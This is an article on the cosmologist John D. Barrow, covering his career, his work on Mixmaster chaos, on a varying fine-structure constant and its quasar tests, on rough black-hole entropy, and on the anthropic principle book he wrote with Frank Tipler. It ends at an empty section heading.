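# John D. Barrow (1952–2020), cosmologist and popular science writer

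## Education, posts and honours, 1952 to 2020

John David Barrow (29 November 1952 – 26 September 2020) was an English cosmologist and a prolific writer of popular science. He studied the origin and structure of the universe, taught at the University of Sussex from 1981, and held a chair at Cambridge from 1999 until his death. His most famous book is *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), written with the physicist Frank Tipler. In the Royal Society memoir *John David Barrow. 29 November 1952—26 September 2020*, Ellis (2022) rates Barrow's research on whether the constants of nature change as his most significant work in physics.

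The constants of nature, such as the strength of gravity, are numbers that physicists measure but do not derive from theory. A physicist can use the measured strength of gravity to calculate a planet's orbit, but the equations do not explain why gravity is not twice as strong. Another constant, the fine-structure constant, written α, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and therefore how tightly atoms hold their electrons. It is a pure number, about 1/137, and is the same in any system of units. Barrow said of the constants that "we have no idea why they take the values they do" (quoted in Wands, 2021, *John David Barrow*).

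### Cosmology in 1974

Barrow began research in 1974, a good time for a mathematician interested in the universe. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, had returned to the centre of physics over the previous two decades, in what the physicist Clifford Will later called its "renaissance". According to *Closing in on the Cosmos* (2019), a history of the period, as confidence in the theory grew, cosmology became both a consequence of it and a way to test it. The steady-state theory, the main rival to the Big Bang, had few defenders left by the 1970s. It held that new matter forms continually, so that an expanding universe always looks the same.

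Much of the reason was the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from every direction that cosmologists interpret as the afterglow of the Big Bang. It settled one question but raised another, because it was almost perfectly uniform. Regions on opposite sides of the sky had the same temperature, even though they were so far apart that, in the standard model of the time, no signal could have passed between them since the beginning. The rate of expansion was just as odd. It matched the universe's gravity so precisely that "It looked like a fix," according to Scientific American's *In Memoriam*. If the early universe had expanded slightly faster, matter would have thinned out before galaxies could form, and if it had expanded slightly more slowly, it would have collapsed long ago.

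Cosmologists could describe these starting conditions but had no accepted explanation for them. Most now favour inflation, a proposed burst of accelerating expansion in the first fraction of a second, which became prominent only around 1981. By then Barrow had been publishing on the problem for five years.

### Wembley, Durham and Oxford

Barrow grew up in Wembley, a part of London he described as "not conducive to observational astronomy", according to the University of Cambridge Faculty of Mathematics obituary. His collaborators Magueijo and Webb (2020) write in *Obituary, Professor John D. Barrow 1952–2020* that his interest in science began at twelve with a chemistry set. He attended Ealing Grammar School for Boys from 1964 to 1971, when sport seemed a more likely career. He had a football trial with Chelsea's juniors, and in 1971 he won the English Schools 800 metres, beating Steve Ovett,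 who won Olympic gold at that distance in 1980.

Barrow studied at Van Mildert College, Durham, where he won the university's mathematics prize in his second year and took a first-class degree in 1974. Most accounts describe the degree as one in mathematics and physics, but his curriculum vitae on file at Academia Europaea, a European learned society, lists only mathematics. Either way, he arrived at Magdalen College, Oxford, that autumn with stronger mathematical training than most astronomers, and considered himself "very lucky" that Dennis Sciama agreed to supervise him.

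Sciama (1926–1999) had probably trained more leading cosmologists than anyone else in Britain. He had been a research student of Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics who, in the 1930s, was the first to explore seriously the idea that a constant of nature might change. *Gravitation and General Relativity at King's College London* (2018) recounts how Sciama spent two years at King's, where he wrote a popular book on his subject, then returned to Cambridge in 1961 and built up a large group. Stephen Hawking joined it only because the astronomer Fred Hoyle could not take him on. The memoir *Stephen William Hawking* (2020) lists the students who followed between 1964 and 1973, including George Ellis, who later wrote Barrow's memoir, Martin Rees, later president of the Royal Society, and Brandon Carter, who coined the term "anthropic principle" in the year Barrow reached Oxford.

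Sciama managed this partly through his temperament. The Hawking memoir describes his "infectious excitement" and says he seemed to know everything going on in physics. A former student, writing in *Anisotropic and inhomogeneous cosmologies*, remembers learning a great deal from tea-table conversations about all of relativity and astrophysics. Sciama taught by example that nobody should divide the field into mathematics and physics, or into the study of stars, galaxies and the universe, since good work needed all of them. He had believed passionately in the steady-state theory, then became an equally eloquent advocate of the Big Bang. *A Realistic Cosmological Model Based on Observations and Some Theory Developed Over the Last 90 Years* (2008), whose author thought the field had settled on the Big Bang too soon, calls him "the only leading cosmologist I have ever met who changed his mind".

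Barrow's later career shows much of this, particularly the refusal to stay within one speciality and the readiness to entertain ideas he did not necessarily believe. Sciama seems to have thought highly of him. A reader who had known them both recalled, in a comment on *R.I.P. John D Barrow (1952-2020)* (2020) on telescoper.blog, that Sciama felt from the first day that he had more to learn from Barrow than Barrow had from him. This account is second-hand, and the same reader adds that Sciama would never name a favourite student.

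Barrow's doctoral thesis, "Non-Uniform Cosmological Models" (1977), dealt with universes less smooth than the standard one, including anisotropic universes, which expand at different rates in different directions. He published his first paper in 1976 and four more in 1977, one of them in *Nature*.

### Christ Church and Berkeley

In 1977 Barrow won both a Junior Research Lectureship at Christ Church, Oxford, and a Lindemann Fellowship, which paid for a year in the United States. He negotiated with Christ Church to spend the first year of the lectureship in the astronomy department at the University of California, Berkeley, and returned to Oxford for the remaining two. When he arrived at the college, the historian Henry Chadwick wondered aloud whether he would live up to Albert Einstein, its previous appointment in general relativity. Barrow went back to Berkeley for 1980–81 on a Miller Fellowship,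 this time in the physics department.

These posts were all temporary and left him free to do research. Magueijo and Webb count more than 30 papers from the four years, on subjects from black holes to the formation of the first atomic nuclei. His work suited both of his departments at Berkeley. Among the astronomers he began a collaboration with Joseph Silk, which led to a joint article in *Scientific American* in 1980 and to his first popular book in 1983. From 1979 his papers also drew increasingly on particle physics, the study of matter at the very high energies that prevailed just after the Big Bang. He was also writing with Tipler, and their first joint paper appeared in *Nature* in 1978.

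### Sussex and the doctoral students

Barrow got his first permanent job in 1981, as a lecturer in the Astronomy Centre at the University of Sussex. He stayed at Sussex for 18 years, becoming a senior lecturer in 1988 and a reader and then a professor in 1989. Research fellowships supported him for much of this period, including one from the national funding council for particle physics and astronomy from 1994 to 1999. Although he was a theorist, he also won seven nights of telescope time on La Palma in 1987 and three at the Anglo-Australian Telescope in 1998.

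Barrow was acting director of the Astronomy Centre in 1989–90 and director from 1995 to 1999, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* and the Royal Society's catalogue. This explains why the Cambridge mathematics faculty's obituary dates his appointment as director to 1989 and Wands's obituary dates it to 1995.

Barrow also began training his own students at Sussex. According to Wands, one of his doctoral students, he supervised 30 doctorates over his career. Wands remembers him as a young professor in the coffee room, trading stories about astronomers with William McCrea, Roger Tayler and Leon Mestel, the department's senior figures.

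Peter Coles, who started under Barrow in 1985, gives the fullest account of him as a supervisor. Barrow first gave him a problem about hotspots in the cosmic microwave background, patches where the radiation is slightly warmer than average. Coles made no progress. In his obituary of Barrow for *The Observatory* (Coles (2021), in *John David Barrow (1952–2020)*), he recalls that he eventually admitted this, expecting Barrow to think him useless and pass him on to somebody else. Barrow replied that he knew the problem was hard and that it sometimes helps to think about something different. He suggested a newly topical question about how rich clusters of galaxies group together. Coles found a result by their next meeting, and Barrow told him to write it up.

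The mathematical trick that had simplified the cluster calculation then worked on the hotspots too, so the abandoned project became Coles's second paper, with Barrow as co-author. Barrow had suggested a huge number of improvements to the draft of the first paper, then struck his own name off it. Coles assumed at the time that his supervisor did not want to be associated with so slight a paper. He later decided that Barrow had been generous, because a sole-author paper is worth a lot to a student at the start of a career. Coles has never insisted on putting his own name on his students' work.

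This account comes from an obituary by a grateful former student, and others found the experience less comfortable. A researcher who spent nine years in the Sussex group recalled, in another comment on telescoper.blog, that doctoral students often had trouble with Barrow's flow of ideas, because every week they went to him with a question about a technical detail and left with four entirely new research projects. The same researcher valued the freedom to work on whatever seemed interesting and called the years there transformational.

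People often asked Coles how Barrow produced so much. Barrow worked hard during the day but was never in the department late at night or at weekends, which he kept for his wife Elizabeth and their three children. He seemed to find writing easy. Coles says that Barrow read deeply on a subject and wrote very little until he knew exactly what he wanted to say.

### Cambridge and the honours

In 1999 Barrow moved to Cambridge as Professor of Mathematical Sciences in the Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, where Sciama had built his group in the 1960s. The post included directing a new education programme, the Millennium Mathematics Project, which made public work a formal part of his job for the first time. He belonged to the department's relativity group and was also active among its particle physicists. He became a fellow of Clare Hall, a college for graduate students,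 where he had lunch every day when he was not travelling. He sat on most of the college's committees and served as vice-president from 2004 to 2007 and as dean from 2017.

The Royal Society elected Barrow a Fellow on 15 May 2003, when he was 50. He thanked Coles for his congratulations and remarked that the Society's first official letters had contained a large bill for the subscription and a form requesting details for his obituary. He received the major prizes for his research late in his career. The Institute of Physics gave him its Dirac Medal in 2015, and the Royal Astronomical Society gave him its Gold Medal in 2016. In 2019 he received the Occhialini Medal, which the Institute awards jointly with the Italian Physical Society.

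Membership of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a Vatican body of 80 scientists of all faiths and none, gave Barrow special satisfaction, according to the Cambridge faculty. The date of his appointment is uncertain. Magueijo and Webb write that Pope Francis appointed him in 2019, and the Royal Society's catalogue gives the same year. Coles dates his election to January 2020, and the Cambridge faculty also gives 2020. He may have been appointed at the end of 2019 and the news released at the start of 2020, but that is a guess.

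Estimates of his output differ as well. He published more than 500 research papers, or more than 550 according to Magueijo and Webb, who also credit him with 22 books between 1983 and 2020. Wands gives 20 books, and the Templeton Prize's *In Memoriam John D Barrow 1952 2020* gives more than 25. The total depends on whether one counts the expanded editions of some books, which Barrow reissued with altered titles, and the several collections of other people's essays that he co-edited. Twenty-two is a fair figure for the books he wrote himself or with a co-author.

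### The last year

Barrow had colon cancer, and for a time he responded well to treatment. Coles heard about the illness around autumn 2019. During the 2020 lockdown, while undergoing chemotherapy and knowing that surgeons could not remove the tumour, Barrow co-wrote 11 scientific papers and finished a book, *One Plus One*. Magueijo and Webb report the number of papers and say he was openly proud of it. One of the last papers concerned the maximum force that gravity might allow in a universe with extra dimensions. The Leverhulme Trust had awarded him a fellowship to continue his research until 2022.

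He and Elizabeth took a final holiday in Italy a few weeks before his death, despite the travel restrictions. He had hoped to give his inaugural talk at the Pontifical Academy's plenary meeting in October but, knowing that his health was failing, arranged for a video of it. He died at home in Cambridge at about four in the morning on 26 September 2020, aged 67.

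## Research on the early universe and on changing constants

### Uneven universes and Mixmaster chaos

General relativity allows far more uneven universes than even ones, so the uniformity of the microwave background called for an explanation. Barrow had studied uneven universes for his thesis under Sciama, and he went on asking how they behave close to the Big Bang. The simplest is the Kasner universe, an empty space that changes size at a different rate along each of three perpendicular directions. Distances along a direction vary as t^p, where t is the time since the Big Bang and p is a fixed exponent. Einstein's equations require the three exponents to meet two conditions:

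p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² = 1

The exponents −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 meet both conditions, since they add up to 1 and so do their squares, 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. The volume of this universe grows in proportion to time, while space expands in two directions and contracts in the third. Traced back towards the Big Bang, the universe becomes longer and thinner, like a needle.

The Mixmaster universe, which the American physicist Charles Misner named after a kitchen mixer, adds curvature to space. In the late 1960s the Soviet physicists Belinski, Khalatnikov and Lifshitz worked out what the curvature does. Going back towards the Big Bang, the universe follows one set of Kasner exponents for a while, until the curvature becomes strong enough to knock it into another set, and this happens again and again without end. A single number, u, fixes all three exponents at any stage. They are −u, 1 + u and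 u(1 + u), each divided by 1 + u + u², so that u = 1 gives the example above. At each change u takes a new value:

u → u − 1 if u ≥ 2

u → 1/(u − 1) if 1 < u < 2

In the early 1980s Barrow studied whether this sequence is chaotic. In a chaotic sequence, tiny differences at the start grow so quickly that long-range prediction fails, even though the rule involves no chance. Two universes that begin with u at 3.30 and 3.31 illustrate the effect.

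| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First universe | 3.30 | 2.30 | 1.30 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Second universe | 3.31 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 1.23 | 4.43 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.43 |

Subtracting 1 leaves the gap unchanged, but each inversion widens it. Barrow worked with a shortened version of the rule, the Gauss map, which jumps from one inversion to the next. *Entropy for A-coupled-expanding Maps and Chaos* (2013) credits his 1982 paper as the first work on the map's chaotic behaviour. He calculated its Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which neighbouring values separate, and its metric entropy, which measures how fast new information appears. The entropy is π²/(6 ln 2), or about 2.37, a value that *Arithmetical Chaos and Quantum Cosmology* (2008) also gives. A small error grows almost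 elevenfold with each jump on average, so a value of u known to ten decimal places becomes unpredictable after about ten jumps.

Other physicists then ran the full equations on computers and found a Lyapunov exponent of zero, which normally means no chaos. A report in *Matters of Gravity, a newsletter for the gravity community, number 2* on a 1993 workshop describes the confusion and suggests that the disagreement might be "semantic rather than substantive". The disagreement arose because a Lyapunov exponent measures growth per unit of time, and relativity has no preferred clock, so an observer can make the growth look slower by choosing a different one. Barrow's result had the same weakness, because the Gauss map also assumes a particular way of dividing up time.

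Cornish and Levin, in *The mixmaster universe*, got round this by looking for a sign of chaos that does not depend on clocks. They considered universes that keep returning to the same u. In the simplest, u = 1/(u − 1), so u is the golden ratio, about 1.618. This universe keeps the same proportions from one bounce to the next while its volume changes, but a universe with a slightly different u soon drifts away from the pattern. The infinitely many unstable repeating universes together form a fractal, a set with structure at every scale. Every observer finds the same fractal, whatever clock they use. Cornish and Levin found it in the full equations as well as in the simplified map, so Barrow had been right about the chaos, although his figures are for the map.

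Physicists now treat the chaos as established and ask where else it occurs. *Mixmaster chaos in an AdS black hole interior* (2023) finds that the same Gauss map applies inside a type of black hole. *Chaos and epoch structure in the deformed Mixmaster universe* (2026) examines whether changes to the equations would weaken the chaos or remove the singularity, the point at which density becomes infinite.

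### What inflation changed

Misner had hoped that the Mixmaster oscillations would mix the early universe until it was smooth. Inflation offered an explanation that didn't require thorough mixing or a special start. A region small enough to have settled to one temperature could have expanded until it was larger than everything astronomers can now see, and the expansion would also have weakened any differences between directions. Inflation would have wiped out most traces of earlier chaos too, which made it harder to connect Barrow's work on Mixmaster with observation.

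Barrow took up the new theory of inflation, and Magueijo and Webb single out his work on intermediate inflation and on the definition of the slow-roll parameters. In intermediate inflation, distances grow as exp(At^f), where A is a positive constant and f lies between 0 and 1. This growth is faster than any fixed power of time but slower than the exponential growth of standard inflation. The slow-roll parameters measure how gradually the energy that drives inflation declines. Inflation lasts while they are small, and cosmologists use them to calculate a proposed model's predictions for the microwave background.

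### Testing α with quasar light

From 1996 Barrow worked with the astronomer John Webb, of the University of New South Wales, to study whether the fine-structure constant, α, has changed. They used quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. A quasar's light passes through clouds of gas on its way to Earth, and atoms in the gas absorb particular wavelengths, leaving dark lines in the spectrum. These wavelengths depend on α, so astronomers can use the lines to work out its value in the cloud billions of years ago. The expansion of the universe also stretches the wavelengths, an effect measured as redshift. It stretches all the wavelengths from a cloud by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same, whereas a different α would change those ratios.

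Earlier astronomers had measured the separation between pairs of lines from a single element, which is proportional to α². The effect is small, so Webb and the physicists Victor Flambaum and Vladimir Dzuba developed the many-multiplet method, which compares different elements. The wavelengths of iron respond strongly to α because an iron nucleus has a large electric charge, and those of magnesium respond much less. In the team's equations, the coefficients for the iron lines run from about 1,400 to 1,800, compared with 120 and 211 for the two magnesium lines. Astronomers can therefore measure the shift in iron relative to magnesium. The method made the test about ten times more sensitive.

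In *A Search for Time Variation of the Fine Structure Constant* (1998), Webb, Flambaum, Barrow and colleagues applied the method to 30 clouds observed with the Keck telescope in Hawaii. On average, α was 11 parts per million (ppm) lower in the clouds than on Earth, with a standard error of 4 ppm. Almost all of this difference came from clouds at redshifts above 1, where the shortfall was 19 ± 5 ppm. In the nearer clouds it was 2 ± 4 ppm, which is consistent with no change.

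The team thought the most likely explanation was extra structure in the gas that they had failed to resolve, and they asked readers to treat the figures as upper limits. But the shift persisted as the sample grew. In *Revision of VLT/UVES constraints on a varying fine-structure constant*, Murphy, Webb and Flambaum report an overall shortfall in α of 5.7 ± 1.1 ppm from 143 Keck spectra. A result five times its standard error is very unlikely to be due to chance. That left either a real change in α or a systematic error, which pushes every measurement the same way and so does not average out.

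### A theory with a varying α

Physicists studying a changing strength of gravity already had a self-consistent theory to work with. *The Behaviour of Varying-Alpha Cosmologies* points out that until then they had no comparable theory for a changing fine-structure constant, α. They could not just put a different value of α into the usual equations, because whatever makes α change has energy of its own, which affects the expansion of the universe.

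In 2002 Sandvik, Barrow and Magueijo, in *A Simple Varying-alpha Cosmology*, supplied such a theory by extending a 1982 proposal by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. Bekenstein had treated the charge of the electron as a field, a quantity that can differ from place to place and from time to time. If ψ is the logarithm of the charge relative to its present value, then α is proportional to e^(2ψ), and ψ obeys

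ψ̈ + 3Hψ̇ = −(2/ω) e^(−2ψ) ζρ

The dots stand for rates of change, H is the expansion rate of the universe, ρ is the density of matter and ω sets how strongly the field resists change. ζ compares the electric and magnetic energy in matter with its total energy. It is positive when electric energy dominates and negative when magnetic energy does. The right-hand side drives changes in α, while the term containing H slows them, like friction.

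The equation implies that α barely changed in the hot early universe, when radiation dominated, because the radiation's electric and magnetic energies cancelled. Once matter dominated, α rose slowly. It levelled off when the expansion began to accelerate, a few billion years ago, and friction became dominant. Without that acceleration, according to *Cosmology and Life*, α would have kept rising to values that rule out life.

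With ζ/ω at −0.0002, this history matched the quasar data then available, which put α 7.2 ± 1.8 ppm below its present value. It also explained why the natural nuclear reactor at Oklo in Gabon, which ran 1.8 billion years ago, shows no change larger than about 0.1 ppm. In the first minutes after the Big Bang, α would have been only 0.007% lower than now, well within the difference of around 1% that observations of the light elements allowed.

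The weak point was the sign of ζ, because electric energy dominates in ordinary matter and would make α fall with time, the opposite of what quasar observations seemed to show. Sandvik and colleagues had to assume that dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the universe's matter, carries mainly magnetic energy. As a test, they proposed looking for the slight extra force that a varying α would produce, which would make objects of different composition fall at slightly different rates. They expected the next generation of experiments to detect it. Barrow and Lip (2011), in *A Generalized Theory of Varying Alpha*, later let ω depend on ψ and found conditions under which α can decrease.

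### Objections and replies

Critics first challenged the shift in 2004, using the Very Large Telescope (VLT) in Chile. Hum Chand and colleagues analysed 23 clouds and found a change of −0.6 ± 0.6 ppm, and *Limits on the time variation of the electromagnetic fine-structure constant* concluded that the data did not support the earlier claims. Murphy and colleagues replied that the fitting procedure had failed. A plot of the quality of the fit against the trial value of α should be a smooth curve, with the best fit at its lowest point. Chand's curves were jagged, which biased the results towards zero and made the error estimates too small. Using the same spectra and the same models of the gas, Murphy and colleagues obtained −4.4 ± 1.6 ppm, or −6.4 ± 3.6 ppm if they allowed for the unexplained scatter. They did not present this as support for the Keck result because they thought the models were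 too simple.

In a larger VLT sample of 153 clouds, Webb's group found that α had been slightly higher in the past on average, not lower. Keck mostly views the northern sky and the VLT the southern, so the group proposed that α varies across the universe, increasing in one direction and decreasing in the other. The statistical significance was about four standard errors, but different faults in the two telescopes could produce the same pattern.

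Whitmore and Murphy (2014), in *Impact of instrumental systematic errors on fine-structure constant measurements with quasar spectra*, found such faults in the wavelength scales of both instruments. Astronomers set the wavelength scale of a spectrum with a lamp whose lines have precisely known wavelengths. Whitmore and Murphy checked the scales by observing asteroids, which reflect sunlight, and stars almost identical to the Sun, and comparing their spectra with a laboratory spectrum of the Sun. Across twenty years of data, the scales were stretched or squeezed, typically by up to 200 metres per second for every 1,000 ångströms of wavelength. In simulations, these distortions reproduced important features of the VLT results at all redshifts and explained part of the Keck shift.

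The original team had checked for this kind of fault in 1998 by running the lamp's own spectrum through their analysis, and the errors they found were far too small to matter. However, the lamp sits inside the spectrograph and its light can take a slightly different path from the quasar's, so their test could not have revealed a distortion that affects only the quasar's light. The objection is damaging, especially because Murphy had led much of the Keck analysis himself. In 2017 Vincent Dumont and Webb replied that the distortions mattered less than Whitmore and Murphy thought. Their reply did not restore confidence in the shift, and astronomers turned to better instruments.

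### The present limits on α

ESPRESSO, a VLT spectrograph designed for this kind of precision, has so far been used to measure α with one quasar. In 2022 Murphy and others reported a change in α of 1.3 ± 1.3 ppm in a cloud in front of the quasar, with a further systematic error of 0.4 ppm. Combining this with results from two other spectrographs limited any change to 2.7 ppm in either direction, at three standard errors. The cloud has a redshift of 1.15, within the narrow range where nine of the ten clouds in the 1998 sample had shown a lower α.

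Webb disputes this reading. In *The Mystery of Alpha and the Isotopes*, Webb, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that analysts who assume an unchanged α while modelling the gas will tend to find that it is unchanged. Their software built 200 models of the ESPRESSO spectrum without human decisions and let α vary throughout. If magnesium in the gas had the same mixture of lighter and heavier isotopes as on Earth, α differed between two neighbouring regions by seven standard errors. If the mixture differed between the regions, the discrepancy fell to two standard errors. The paper, which Magueijo co-wrote, suggests that a model by David Mota and Barrow, in which α responds to the clumping of matter, could explain a real difference. An unusual mixture of isotopes seems the less drastic explanation, though astronomers do not yet have good measurements of isotopes at such distances.

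The tightest limit comes from radio astronomy, which avoids both problems because an atomic clock sets the frequency scale and lines from different isotopes do not overlap. In *A sub-ppm upper limit on the cosmological variations* (2025), Muller, Beelen and colleagues used the ALMA telescope array in Chile to compare water with methylidyne, a molecule of one carbon and one hydrogen atom. The methylidyne lines are more than ten times as sensitive to α as the metal lines in the quasar work, and the water line is not sensitive to it. The team observed on 18 dates and found that α was within 0.55 ppm of its present value about halfway back to the Big Bang, again at three standard errors.

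A second cloud gave a limit of 1.5 ppm. The two clouds lie in nearly opposite parts of the sky, each within 40 degrees of one end of the proposed gradient. If the gradient were real, α should differ between them by about 13 ppm. Muller and colleagues found a difference of at most 1.6 ppm, far less than predicted, though two clouds are a small sample.

Galaxy surveys have much larger samples but cannot yet match this precision. Jiang (2024), in *Constraints on the spacetime variation of the fine-structure constant*, measured the gap between two bright oxygen lines in the spectra of about 110,000 galaxies observed with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. α appeared to vary by 20 to 30 ppm, but Jiang attributed this to the wavelength scale, where an error of only 0.002 to 0.003 ångströms would produce the same effect. James Webb Space Telescope spectra of 522 galaxies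 from much further back in time, at redshifts from 3 to 10, give a change of 40 ± 70 ppm, according to *Measuring the Time Variation of the Fine-structure Constant with Quasars* (2024).

The shift that Barrow and Webb reported was therefore most likely an instrumental effect, as Muller and colleagues also judge. The theory has not been ruled out, because its central number, ζ/ω, is adjustable, and a smaller value makes α vary too little to have been detected. But each new limit narrows the range of possible values, and the theory has lost the observation that first motivated it.

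### The rough black hole

In *The Area of a Rough Black Hole*, Barrow (2020) asked whether a black hole might, at the smallest scales, look like the Covid-19 virus, then widely pictured as a sphere covered with attachments that enlarge its surface. The question matters because a black hole's entropy, roughly the amount of information it hides, depends on the area of its horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes.

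Barrow imagined a sphere with smaller spheres touching its surface, still smaller ones touching those, and so on. If each sphere carries ten others, each with a third of its radius, every new generation has 10/27 of the volume of the one before, so the total volume approaches about 1.6 times that of the original sphere. But each generation has 10/9 of the previous one's area, so the total area grows without limit. A black hole could in principle have a finite volume and an enormous surface.

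In the standard theory, entropy is proportional to A/A_Pl, the horizon's area divided by the Planck area, the tiny unit at which physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to matter. Barrow replaced this with

S ≈ (A/A_Pl)^(1 + Δ/2)

where A is the area of the smooth horizon and Δ measures the roughness. Δ = 0 means a smooth surface and gives the standard result. Δ = 1 means the most intricate surface possible, which holds as much information as a volume would. For the observable universe, the entropy rises from about 10^120 at Δ = 0 to 10^180 at Δ = 1.

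Barrow called this a toy model and admitted that he had not derived the roughness from any theory of quantum gravity. *Look beyond additivity and extensivity of entropy* (2024) adds that the formula has no statistical basis, whereas physicists normally obtain entropy by counting a system's possible arrangements. Barrow thought that rough black holes would evaporate sooner, because a larger surface radiates more, but *Barrow entropies in black hole thermodynamics* (2025) finds that they would last longer. The results differ because Barrow kept the usual temperature and enlarged the area, while the later calculation derives the temperature from the new entropy, which makes the black hole colder.

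Nobody can observe a horizon closely enough to see such roughness, so theorists test Barrow's entropy indirectly. They apply it to the horizon of the whole universe, work out how it would change the expansion, and compare the result with observations. Luciano, Paliathanasis and Saridakis (2025), in *Barrow and Tsallis entropies after the DESI DR2 BAO data*, used exploding stars, the ages of galaxies and DESI's second release of data on how galaxies are spaced. Their best-fitting Δ is negative, though zero lies within two standard errors for three of their four combinations of data. Barrow's model allows only values from 0 to 1, because roughness can only add area to a surface, so a negative Δ, if confirmed, would count against the model.

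Other researchers use the formula to build models of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. *Constraints on Barrow and Tsallis Holographic Dark Energy from DESI DR2* (2025) tests one such model, and *Observational constraints on Barrow holographic dark energy* (2026) tests another in which dark energy interacts with a form of dark matter that is not cold. Any limit on Δ depends on the dark energy model as well as the entropy formula, so it is weak evidence about the surfaces of actual black holes.

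## The book with Frank Tipler on the anthropic principle and the future of intelligence

While studying Mixmaster chaos in the early 1980s, Barrow was also writing *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), a book of about 700 pages, with Frank Tipler, an American mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans. Tipler specialised in general relativity, and their joint 1978 paper was about what physicists must know about the universe's unevenness to predict its distant future. In the book, they thank Sciama for encouraging them to begin and the physicist John Wheeler, who wrote the foreword, for prodding them to finish. They started from a collection of largely unpublished results about coincidences among the constants of nature on which human life seemed to depend.

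### Dicke, Carter and the four principles

Dirac had noticed one such coincidence in 1937. The strength of gravity between two protons, written as a pure number like α, is

α_G = Gm²/ħc

where G is Newton's constant of gravity, m the mass of a proton, c the speed of light and ħ the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects. It comes to roughly 10⁻³⁹. The observable universe contains about 10⁷⁹ protons and neutrons, which is close to 1/α_G². That total, N, rises with time as light arrives from farther away, so Dirac concluded that G must be falling to keep the two in step.

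The American physicist Robert Dicke explained the match without changing G. In a universe of age t, N is about c³t/Gm. An ordinary star burns for roughly ħ/(α_G mc²), and substituting this for t gives N ≈ 1/α_G². Observers living while ordinary stars shine will therefore find Dirac's coincidence, and observers could not exist much earlier or later. Barrow spent years testing whether constants change, but he and Tipler agreed with Dicke on this point.

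In 1974 Brandon Carter gave this kind of reasoning its name and split it into a weak and a strong form. Barrow and Tipler restated both and added two more:

- The weak anthropic principle: the conditions that our existence as observers requires restrict what we observe.
- The strong anthropic principle: the universe must have properties that let life develop in it at some stage.
- The participatory anthropic principle, which is Wheeler's: observers are necessary to bring the universe into being.
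- The final anthropic principle: intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out.

Barrow and Tipler considered the weak principle uncontroversial and called the strong and final ones "quite speculative". Wheeler based the participatory principle on quantum mechanics, in which a particle has no definite state until something measures it. In *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1988), the philosopher Fred Hallberg objected that observers evolved through reactions between particular molecules, so definite events must have happened before there was anyone to observe them. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Nick Bostrom credited Barrow and Tipler with bringing the subject to a wider audience but complained that their new names added to its "terminological disorder".

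### Is the weak principle empty?

Barrow and Tipler argued that observers could only find themselves in a vast universe, so its size is not a sign that life is unimportant, as philosophers had often thought. Living things need carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus, but the Big Bang produced mainly hydrogen and helium. Stars fuse these into heavier elements and scatter them when they explode, which takes around ten billion years. Because the universe expands during that time, it must be at least ten billion light years in extent before anyone can measure it. A universe the size of a single galaxy would contain enough matter for a hundred billion suns but be less than a year old.

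In a review of the book for The New York Review of Books in May 1986, the science writer Martin Gardner called the weak anthropic principle a "trivial tautology" and compared it to deducing the position of his ears and nose from the fact that he wore spectacles. The philosopher John Earman also found it hard to see the principle as more than a tautology. The physicist Heinz Pagels had complained in 1985 that anthropic arguments explain nothing. Stephen Hawking and Barry Collins had used one to account for the evenness of the universe, whereas inflation offered a mechanism. Gardner acknowledged that Barrow and Tipler were just as critical of Hawking and Collins's argument.

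Hallberg answered that the principle does not have the logical form of a tautology. He compared it to Kant's method of starting from something given, such as our ability to recognise objects, and working out what must be true for it to be possible. This defends arguments that use the principle better than it defends the principle itself. The principle alone is trivially true, but Dicke's conclusion also depends on how long stars burn, which could have been different. Pagels still had a point, because the weak principle cannot explain how the constants came to have values that allow stars.

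### The case for being alone

Barrow and Tipler began their argument for the final anthropic principle with the strong anthropic principle. If the universe had to produce life, they thought, it would be odd for life to die out before it had affected the universe on a large scale. Hallberg counted at least nine speculative inferences between this idea and the end of the book, the first being that intelligence is so rare that humans may be the only technological species in the galaxy.

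Part of the case came from Carter, who supposed that intelligence can evolve only after several steps, each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where every step happens in time, the last is likely to come near the end of the habitable period. If there were seven such steps, the Earth would stay habitable for less than another eighth of the 4.6 billion years that have already passed, or under 600 million years. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1986, Tipler cited this prediction against Gardner's claim that the weak principle is untestable.

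The other part was an argument from space travel. Barrow and Tipler assumed that any species able to send radio signals between stars would soon be able to send robot probes that build copies of themselves from local material. Such probes would fill the galaxy within 300 million years. None has turned up in the Solar System, although many stars are old enough for their planets to have produced a civilisation long ago. Barrow and Tipler concluded that the chance of a civilisation arising on an Earth-like planet within five billion years of life's appearance there is below one in ten billion.

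Gardner reports that the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Their own model filled the galaxy in under a billion years, so they did not dispute the speed, but they thought an advanced civilisation would choose to keep such machines under control. Barrow and Tipler countered that a civilisation contains many groups with different aims, and only one has to launch a probe. Their counterargument is strong if such probes are cheap and reliable, but it has little bearing on species that never build them.

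Stephen Jay Gould objected on biological grounds, accusing Tipler of misunderstanding evolutionists. According to Gould, they mean that the exact path to humans was improbable, not that every path to intelligence is. Tipler replied in his letter that the evolutionists George Gaylord Simpson and Ernst Mayr had privately assured him that he had understood them correctly. He may have, but their assurance does not settle how many other paths to intelligence exist.

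In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright challenged Carter's premise in a reassessment of the "hard steps" in *Science Advances*. They proposed that complex life had to wait for changes to the Earth's surface, such as the build-up of enough oxygen in the air. Humans would then have appeared late because geological change is slow, and the delay would not be evidence of a series of lucky accidents. Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages since extinct. The proposal still needs testing, and it does not affect the argument from missing probes.

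### Cheap probes

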